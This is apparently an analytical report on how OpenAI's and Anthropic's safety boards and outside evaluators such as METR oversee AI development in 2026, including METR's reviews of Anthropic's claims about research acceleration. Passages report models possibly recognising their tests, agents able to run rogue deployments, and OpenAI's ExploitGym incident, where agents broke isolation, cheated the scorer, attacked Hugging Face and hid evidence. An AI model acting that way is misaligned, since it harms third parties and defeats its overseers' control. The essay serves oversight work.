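Jain's reasons concerned the model's behaviour and did not refer to a capability threshold. The attorneys general had this kind of case in mind when they insisted that the committee have the power to halt a release that the thresholds would permit. But the explanation came from management, and CBS did not mention the committee. The committee may have pressed for the decision, agreed with it, or only heard about it.

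The refusal is good evidence that OpenAI's executives will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons, but weak evidence about the committee, which matters most when executives want to go ahead. A case where management proposed a release and the directors delayed it would be a better test, but neither Astra decision is known to be such a case.

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the choice but argued that a private company should not be making it. Strengthening the committee would not answer this objection, because its members are directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. They would be better able to hold the company to its mission, but the public would still have no vote.

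### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026, eight days after the Astra designation, Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The old board had discussed him and other safety specialists as possible directors in 2023. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and tested advanced models for the US government.

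The OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. His observer role appears to meet Delaware's demand for a second Foundation director who is not also a director of the company, a few weeks ahead of the one-year deadline.

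If the committee's problem was a lack of technical knowledge, Christiano should make a large difference. He can judge whether testers tried hard enough to get a model's best performance, or whether a clean score might mean that the model detected that it was being tested. The committee already had Kolter, but two specialists can challenge each other, and the other directors no longer depend on one person's reading of the evidence.

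Christiano used to work at OpenAI and may share assumptions with his former colleagues, which raises a fair question about his independence. But he has been unusually blunt about the company he now oversees. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and warned that these were subjective estimates, not based on a precise model.

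He also told readers not to treat his appointment as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and to judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, outsiders can verify that he has a seat and that the committee has the power to stop a release, but not what the committee receives or whether it has ever changed a decision.

His presence gives outsiders one possible signal. If a respected specialist found that executives were ignoring the committee or withholding evidence from it, he could resign and say so in general terms. Silence would be harder to interpret, because committee members may have a duty to keep what they learn confidential.

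The appointment also took one of the field's best-known specialists away from the government's testing of advanced models. Christiano remained a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that does this testing, but he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The recusals prevent him from judging a model for the government when he oversees its release as a director, and from seeing a competitor's confidential results. Few people have both the expertise and the companies' trust, so moving one of them to a board can weaken oversight elsewhere.

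### Anthropic's trust and who decides there

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of the company's directors, up to a majority. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 to work for the government.

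The trust's main power is to elect board directors. It can choose people who take safety seriously, and they can replace the chief executive, but the trust does not approve individual models. Electing directors is a slow way to influence a release that may be only days away, and its effect depends on whom the trustees choose. Their first two choices, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent and Reed Hastings of Netflix, had run large technology businesses but were not AI safety specialists.

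Anthropic designed the trust so that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change its terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as protection in case an experimental arrangement went wrong, but it also limits the trustees' independence from shareholders.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, governs decisions about models. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence and safeguards were good enough to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the trust, along with the Capability Report it was based on and any feedback from inside and outside the company. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced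 that version with one built around regular risk reports.

OpenAI's committee has an explicit power to halt a release but is not promised copies of the main reports. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the board and trustees received the main report without having to ask, but their agreement was not required before a release. A director who receives the full report can notice a weak test that would have been left out of a briefing, although the report still comes from the staff whose judgement is in question.

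### What the other companies disclose

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have described review by people inside the company. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 named internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, that would approve the response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. Meta's framework from the same month left approval with a leadership team, which could ask for more tests or safeguards first. xAI's framework of August 2025 assigned named risks to particular employees. Outside directors have no defined role in these arrangements comparable to that of OpenAI's committee.

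### Expert directors and management's evidence

An expert committee can judge questions that an approval record cannot settle, such as whether a 91.5% refusal rate is safe enough for a model that can break into well-protected systems. Judging that requires an understanding of how attackers work and where such tests go wrong. Independence also matters, because a specialist whose job depends on the chief executive may hesitate to press safety concerns.

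The objection is that these directors still work mostly from material that management selects. Kolter and Christiano are likely to notice if an expected test is missing, and can demand it, but they would probably not learn of a strange failure in a training run if the staff who saw it thought it was minor.

OpenAI's committee would therefore probably gain more now from better access than from another expert. The company could send members both reports and the advisory group's recommendation, including any dissent, before each major release. This would add little security risk, since a handful of vetted directors can judge the evidence without seeing the code for an attack. OpenAI could also publish a sentence with each release saying whether the committee reviewed it beforehand and whether members required changes. Outsiders would still have to take the company's word, but the statement would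 be specific enough for a court or an attorney general to check against the minutes.

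## METR's reviews of what Anthropic said about AI speeding up its own research

Anthropic's researchers use Claude to help build the next version of Claude. If Claude helps enough, each model will speed up work on its successor, and dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little or no human involvement. Outsiders can hardly judge how close Anthropic is to that point, because most of the evidence is in the company's records, such as test scores for unreleased models.

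Anthropic publishes its judgement in risk reports, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has checked several of them. METR has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, according to KSL, although AI companies give it access to their models and usage credits.

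In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low. By November, it had told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress.

### Early reviews of sabotage risk

METR's first reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In a pilot report, Anthropic argued that this risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. Anthropic also gave further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR acknowledged that it had to assume many of the answers were given in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer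 trying to game the review.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's argument and the redactions Anthropic made for the public version. METR again had the full text, including five passages missing from the public report.

The main disagreement was about evaluation awareness. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests of its behaviour, which would make good results less reassuring. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

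That last piece of evidence arrives only after a release, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model. It is also missing for models that a company uses only internally, and those models matter most for research speed.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a separate section on automated research. The company reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because the model could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other sciences. Claude had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's automated tests of this ability, so those tests were no longer informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, and reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

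The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest answer Anthropic offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have ticked that box whether they each put the chance at 45% or at 1%, but an overseer would view those two results very differently. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

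Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant. It reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR received only summaries of the conversations, though it saw no reason to suspect strong pressure.

Even a friendly follow-up can skew a survey if it goes only to people who gave alarming answers. Someone who misread the question and ticked a high number gets a chance to correct the answer, but someone who mistakenly ticked the lowest box does not, so the corrections can only make the model look less capable.

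One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short, saying the person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the accurate result was 15 people who put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one who had not answered.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title and opening told staff that it would help rule in or out ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter tier of safeguards. The heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these issues minor. It was more concerned about relying on people's own judgements of how AI affects their work, especially with a model they have hardly used, because its own randomised trials with programmers had made it doubt such judgements.

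Anthropic's survey asked about complete replacement of researchers, so even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of the research, progress could speed up enormously without any model replacing a researcher outright.

METR also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably true, but Anthropic had not shown it.

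### Why METR agreed anyway

METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested the model was not capable enough, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science.

Anthropic had also privately given METR the model's scores on a capability index, examples of its mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. These helped, but METR still thought it needed the outside evidence.

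The February judgement was therefore probably correct, but a director who read the report at the time had no good way to know that. An overseer who waited for METR's review, published on 8 May, would have received it when Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

Mythos Preview had improved unusually fast, and Anthropic's explanation was even harder to check. Anthropic credited human research for the gains it could identify, and said it had interviewed the people involved and confirmed that AI had not helped significantly. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic calling the interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly because the details were sensitive. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail.

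METR did the May review under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could say if it had, but Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. METR accepted this while the process was a pilot, but said it wanted future companies to have only the right to make redactions.

A company's power to veto publication seriously weakens a review as a check, because readers see only the reviews the company doesn't block. Anthropic reduced this problem by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have asked why if it had never appeared.

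Anthropic received a list of METR's objections on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. METR then wrote and published two versions of its review. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make corrections, including one to the miscounted answer. METR told readers to rely on the first. Each version has an appendix on how the two differ, so even after a correction the public could learn how Anthropic had first presented the survey.

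### The public and private August reports

In its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic had set a threshold at that factor in its policy. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where, with AI's help, a single year brings as much progress as two years did before. Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

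METR also received a private version of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

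The public sentence was not false, because it matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how uncertain that guess was. Near a threshold, that uncertainty is the most useful thing an overseer can learn. A regulator who reads "just below, possibly above" would probably ask what safeguards are ready, but may put the question aside for six months after reading "not yet".

Secrecy is a poor explanation for this particular omission, because a rival would have learned nothing from the words "roughly two" about how Anthropic had achieved the speed-up. Anthropic might have had another good reason for its wording, such as wanting to give one clear answer, but readers of the public version did not know that it had made a choice about the wording.

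KSL quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. It gives less support to Anthropic's judgement of those models' capabilities, saying they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

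Anthropic had invited METR to do this work. thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, and he thought it should do so next time. The trust could have commissioned the same experts, with the advantage that they would have answered to someone other than the company's management.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

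From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's description of its access, quoted by thezvi, includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with samples of the test tasks
- past data on the efficiency of training methods and the computing power used for training
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that they had done on their own
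- staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with important employees.

In May METR had recommended tracking efficiency and spending, because such figures can show a speed-up before a finished model does. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data and discussing it with METR. The interviews excluded the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic declined to provide relevant information.

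METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison of the past year with October 2023 to October 2025.

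The scores of unreleased models made a large difference to this result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models, known to METR as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. thezvi argues that someone who looked only at released models could explain the data as a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared, with no change in the underlying rate. He thinks the newer scores rule this out. Outsiders working with public models could easily have reached the wrong answer, however skilled they were.

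The result also surprised METR's team, which had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. METR was sceptical because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress in AI has depended on ever more computing power, according to uncutnews.ch's German reprint of its report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. A marked acceleration would therefore probably need remarkable growth in some other input.

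### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that this other input was not faster growth in training compute. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration in late 2025, but Rodriguez says METR did not think these could explain how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

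Whether Anthropic has crossed a policy threshold set at twice the earlier pace of progress depends partly on whether the threshold counts total progress or only AI's share. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the simplest way of dividing it up gives 1.8 times the old pace for AI alone, which is below the threshold. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, which would give about 1.2 or 2.6 for AI alone. Anthropic could therefore be on either side of the threshold.

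Anthropic's employees told METR that AI mostly worked as their assistant, although they saw early signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. The pace of research had roughly doubled even though people still directed it and no model had replaced them. This was close to the possibility METR had raised in May.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these polls very little weight because staff had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR had been just as sceptical in the spring, when the opinions of Anthropic's staff pointed towards low risk,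 and this consistency is a good reason to take its judgement seriously.

METR also listed ways it could be wrong. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if further automation keeps speeding up the research.

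METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Anthropic's own public figures had been lower. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document the company published about the model and its tests) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times.

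| Where the figure appeared | Speed-up | What to know about it |
|---|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Below 2 | Anthropic left out the doubts in the private version |
| August risk report, private version | Just below 2, possibly above | Brinsa reports METR's calculation of 1.97 from one indicator |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | A minimum, reported by thezvi |
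| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Lacked data on newer unreleased models, according to Infobae |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Included unreleased models |

These figures are consistent. "At least 1.5" is true if the actual figure is 1.9, and the interval around METR's estimate includes 1.7. But a legislator who read only the Opus 5.5 card in September could reasonably have thought Anthropic was well short of its threshold, even though the company had privately told METR a month earlier that it might already have passed it.

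### What readers of the November report could not see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Rodriguez says the redacted material included most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, and thezvi says it included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information.

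This goes well beyond May, when Anthropic had a veto and removed nothing. METR had seen much more this time, including much more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. An outsider with deeper access may reach a better conclusion but be able to show the public less of the basis for it.

METR said that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The problem is worse because much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and NDTV reports uncertainty and some disagreement within METR's team. The public would lose less by not seeing the evidence if everyone who had read it agreed on how to interpret it.

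There are good reasons to trust METR. It publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May, and in November it specified for readers what kind of evidence was missing. It also does not need Anthropic's money. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

METR needs companies to invite it, however, and a company that dislikes a review can ask someone else next time. This gives any evaluator a reason to be tactful. METR also worked mainly from data that Anthropic's staff had collected, so it could have missed records it wasn't given.

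### McCandlish's defence and the critics' reply

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which he said would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called the decision to redact a trade-off, thought Anthropic had made the right call, and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

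The argument that publishing the details would give other companies a roadmap is strong. If a few techniques have nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, describing them in detail could help other companies do the same, including some that take fewer precautions. Anyone who thinks research is already moving too fast should want those details kept secret.

But the same details are among Anthropic's most valuable trade secrets, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or for profit. Brinsa complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. thezvi would also have liked fewer redactions, but he accepted them if there would otherwise have been no report, and he praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation.

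thezvi also supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic to obtain the full report. I think this is the best answer to McCandlish, because the harm he described comes from publication. A confidential copy for a congressional committee would give rivals no roadmap unless it leaked. Leaks are a real danger, and METR itself disclosed two security incidents this year, though it believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information. But the danger from a few controlled copies is much smaller than the danger from a public document.

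McCandlish did not mention whether Anthropic's directors, its trustees or any government had read the full version. If they have, the redactions matter much less for oversight, because the people with authority can judge the evidence or hire someone who can. Otherwise, they are no better placed to judge it than the public. A second evaluator could also read all 100 pages and announce whether it agrees with METR, which would give the public useful information without revealing any techniques.

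Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the embarrassing finding that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. The finding came out in the same month that the company planned to sell shares to the public. But investors may not have minded, since rapid progress also makes the company more attractive to them.

### Anthropic's position on its threshold

Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that the company had apparently already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering the company's status under the policy and the new safety and security measures it was taking.

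In a share-sale filing on 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change from an earlier version of the prospectus, which had warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company said it had based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

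One day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. But someone responsible for approving Mythos 5.2 could read its card and conclude that the stricter safeguards were not yet due, while an investor learned that the company as a whole had reached the threshold.

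METR may have influenced the decision, but the timing is weak evidence that it did. Anthropic had already warned investors that the threshold might be close, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The determination was the cautious choice. Anthropic no longer has to settle whether AI's share of the speed-up is 1.8 or 2.1 before it acts, and outsiders can hold the company to its determination without seeing the redacted evidence.

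Directors can now ask whether Anthropic has the protections against theft and the internal monitoring that it planned to have by this point. METR's November assessment covered the speed of research, so it is little help to them in answering that question.

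## Outside assessors working inside the companies

METR could estimate the pace of Anthropic's research because Anthropic gave it access to records that outsiders do not normally see. During 2026, AI companies also let outside researchers test unreleased models, read internal code and work in their offices. Each time, the company and the researchers had to agree on what the researchers could see and publish, and on who chose the questions.

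### Four companies open their internal models

AI companies now give much of their own work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In February and March 2026, METR examined how risky this was at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the notes a model writes to itself while working on a problem. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored the agents.

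According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have made one highly robust against security and monitoring, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

METR examined each company's use of AI over a set period instead of waiting for a new model to come out. This let it cover models that the public had never used.

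The four companies decided which of their private facts METR could publish, but METR did not need their approval for the report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. It had less freedom in its May review for Anthropic, which the company could have vetoed.

However, METR let any company leave the exercise without public notice until the company approved the use of its private information. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined, disliked METR's findings and left. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting detail.

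METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices are understandable for a pilot that depends on companies volunteering, but a regulator with few inspectors would badly want to know which of the four was the most lax.

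### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they worked together on ways to cheat the program that scored them. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the scoring worked.

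These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI had let in three investigators, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. It first invited them for two days at the end of July, but they spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

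If OpenAI had held the investigators to two days, they might have confidently reported wrong findings. They had thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of some project. On the third visit they learned that it was part of the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Cotra said the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a *New York Times* report carried by The Indian Express.

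Three people could not read about 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI supplied the computing credits, worth about $400,000. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", because the reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed it. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported the researchers' warning that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. The models doing the analysis were also similar to those involved in the attack, so they may have shared some blind spots.

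The day before the first visit, METR published its views on what such an inquiry needs. According to The Decoder, these needs include the ability to run all the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. The investigators got a large share of the transcripts and could ask staff questions. But OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts were from the last week of that period. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope.

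The same was true of a later episode in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, thought it was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

OpenAI published its own 38-page technical report at the same time, covering the whole two months in less depth. The outside investigators reached no conclusion about OpenAI's account. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreed scope of its work did not include checking the report's claims, OpenAI's investigation process or its planned fixes. OpenAI had also drawn on METR's findings when writing its report, so agreement between the two reports is weak evidence that OpenAI was right. For most of the two months, there is no outside account to compare with OpenAI's.

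OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR said that the text notes any other removal that was important to METR's conclusions.

The investigators also edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced some of their decisions. Still, OpenAI's control over the terms did not keep damaging facts out of the report, which revealed the scale of the agents' cooperation and their efforts to hide evidence.

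### Three weeks with OpenAI's monitoring system

During the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood were also testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. Each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. The broadcaster CNA reported that the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that "never left the premises". METR had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year.

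The researchers found weaknesses in the system. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact it, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, though they could in some earlier work. Readers therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a few technical details or a major finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

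The case for secrecy is perhaps stronger for this report than for any other material in these exercises, because a description of how to get past a monitor would help anyone trying to do so. But that is no reason to keep it from OpenAI's directors. The Safety and Security Committee could ask to see all 61 pages and to have the same researchers return to test the fixes. Neither CNA's report nor METR's public listing of the exercise mentions the committee.

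### The September pledges and the fear of leaks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September essay that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding outsiders' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

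The contracts took longer, and as late as 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

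The companies reasonably feared that assessors would carry secrets to rivals. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who has learned how one company trains its models cannot forget it when visiting the other. Even an honest assessor could reveal that a competitor has tried something by asking a well-informed question.

The two sides discussed having company employees watch the assessors at work, and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would reduce the risk of leaks but could make the assessments worse. Staff are less likely to admit to a problem when a colleague is listening. And an assessor confined to one company can't recognise when it is unusually careless, because they haven't seen others from the inside.

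Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, thinks the problem is solvable. She pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. The analogy holds for secrecy, but inspectors in those industries often have legal authority, while AI assessors mostly work under a contract with the company they are assessing. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

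More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for outside evaluation. They wanted evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also restricts what its own staff can share. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators.

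The fullest account is the *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. OpenAI dismissed the three a week later.

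The researchers say OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry and has since joined METR. All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

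Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

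OpenAI said all three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes its research leaders as referring to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", which the researchers had sent to OpenAI's directors and safety committees. The company said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It did not publicly describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

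Outsiders cannot tell who is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi conceded that an employer can have good legal and ethical reasons for not publishing its case against a former employee, though he thought OpenAI's record justified scepticism. Korbak called the disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and Ilya Sutskever had used disappearing email to send his memo to the old board. But the messages leave less of a record that could prove a leak or clear the people involved.

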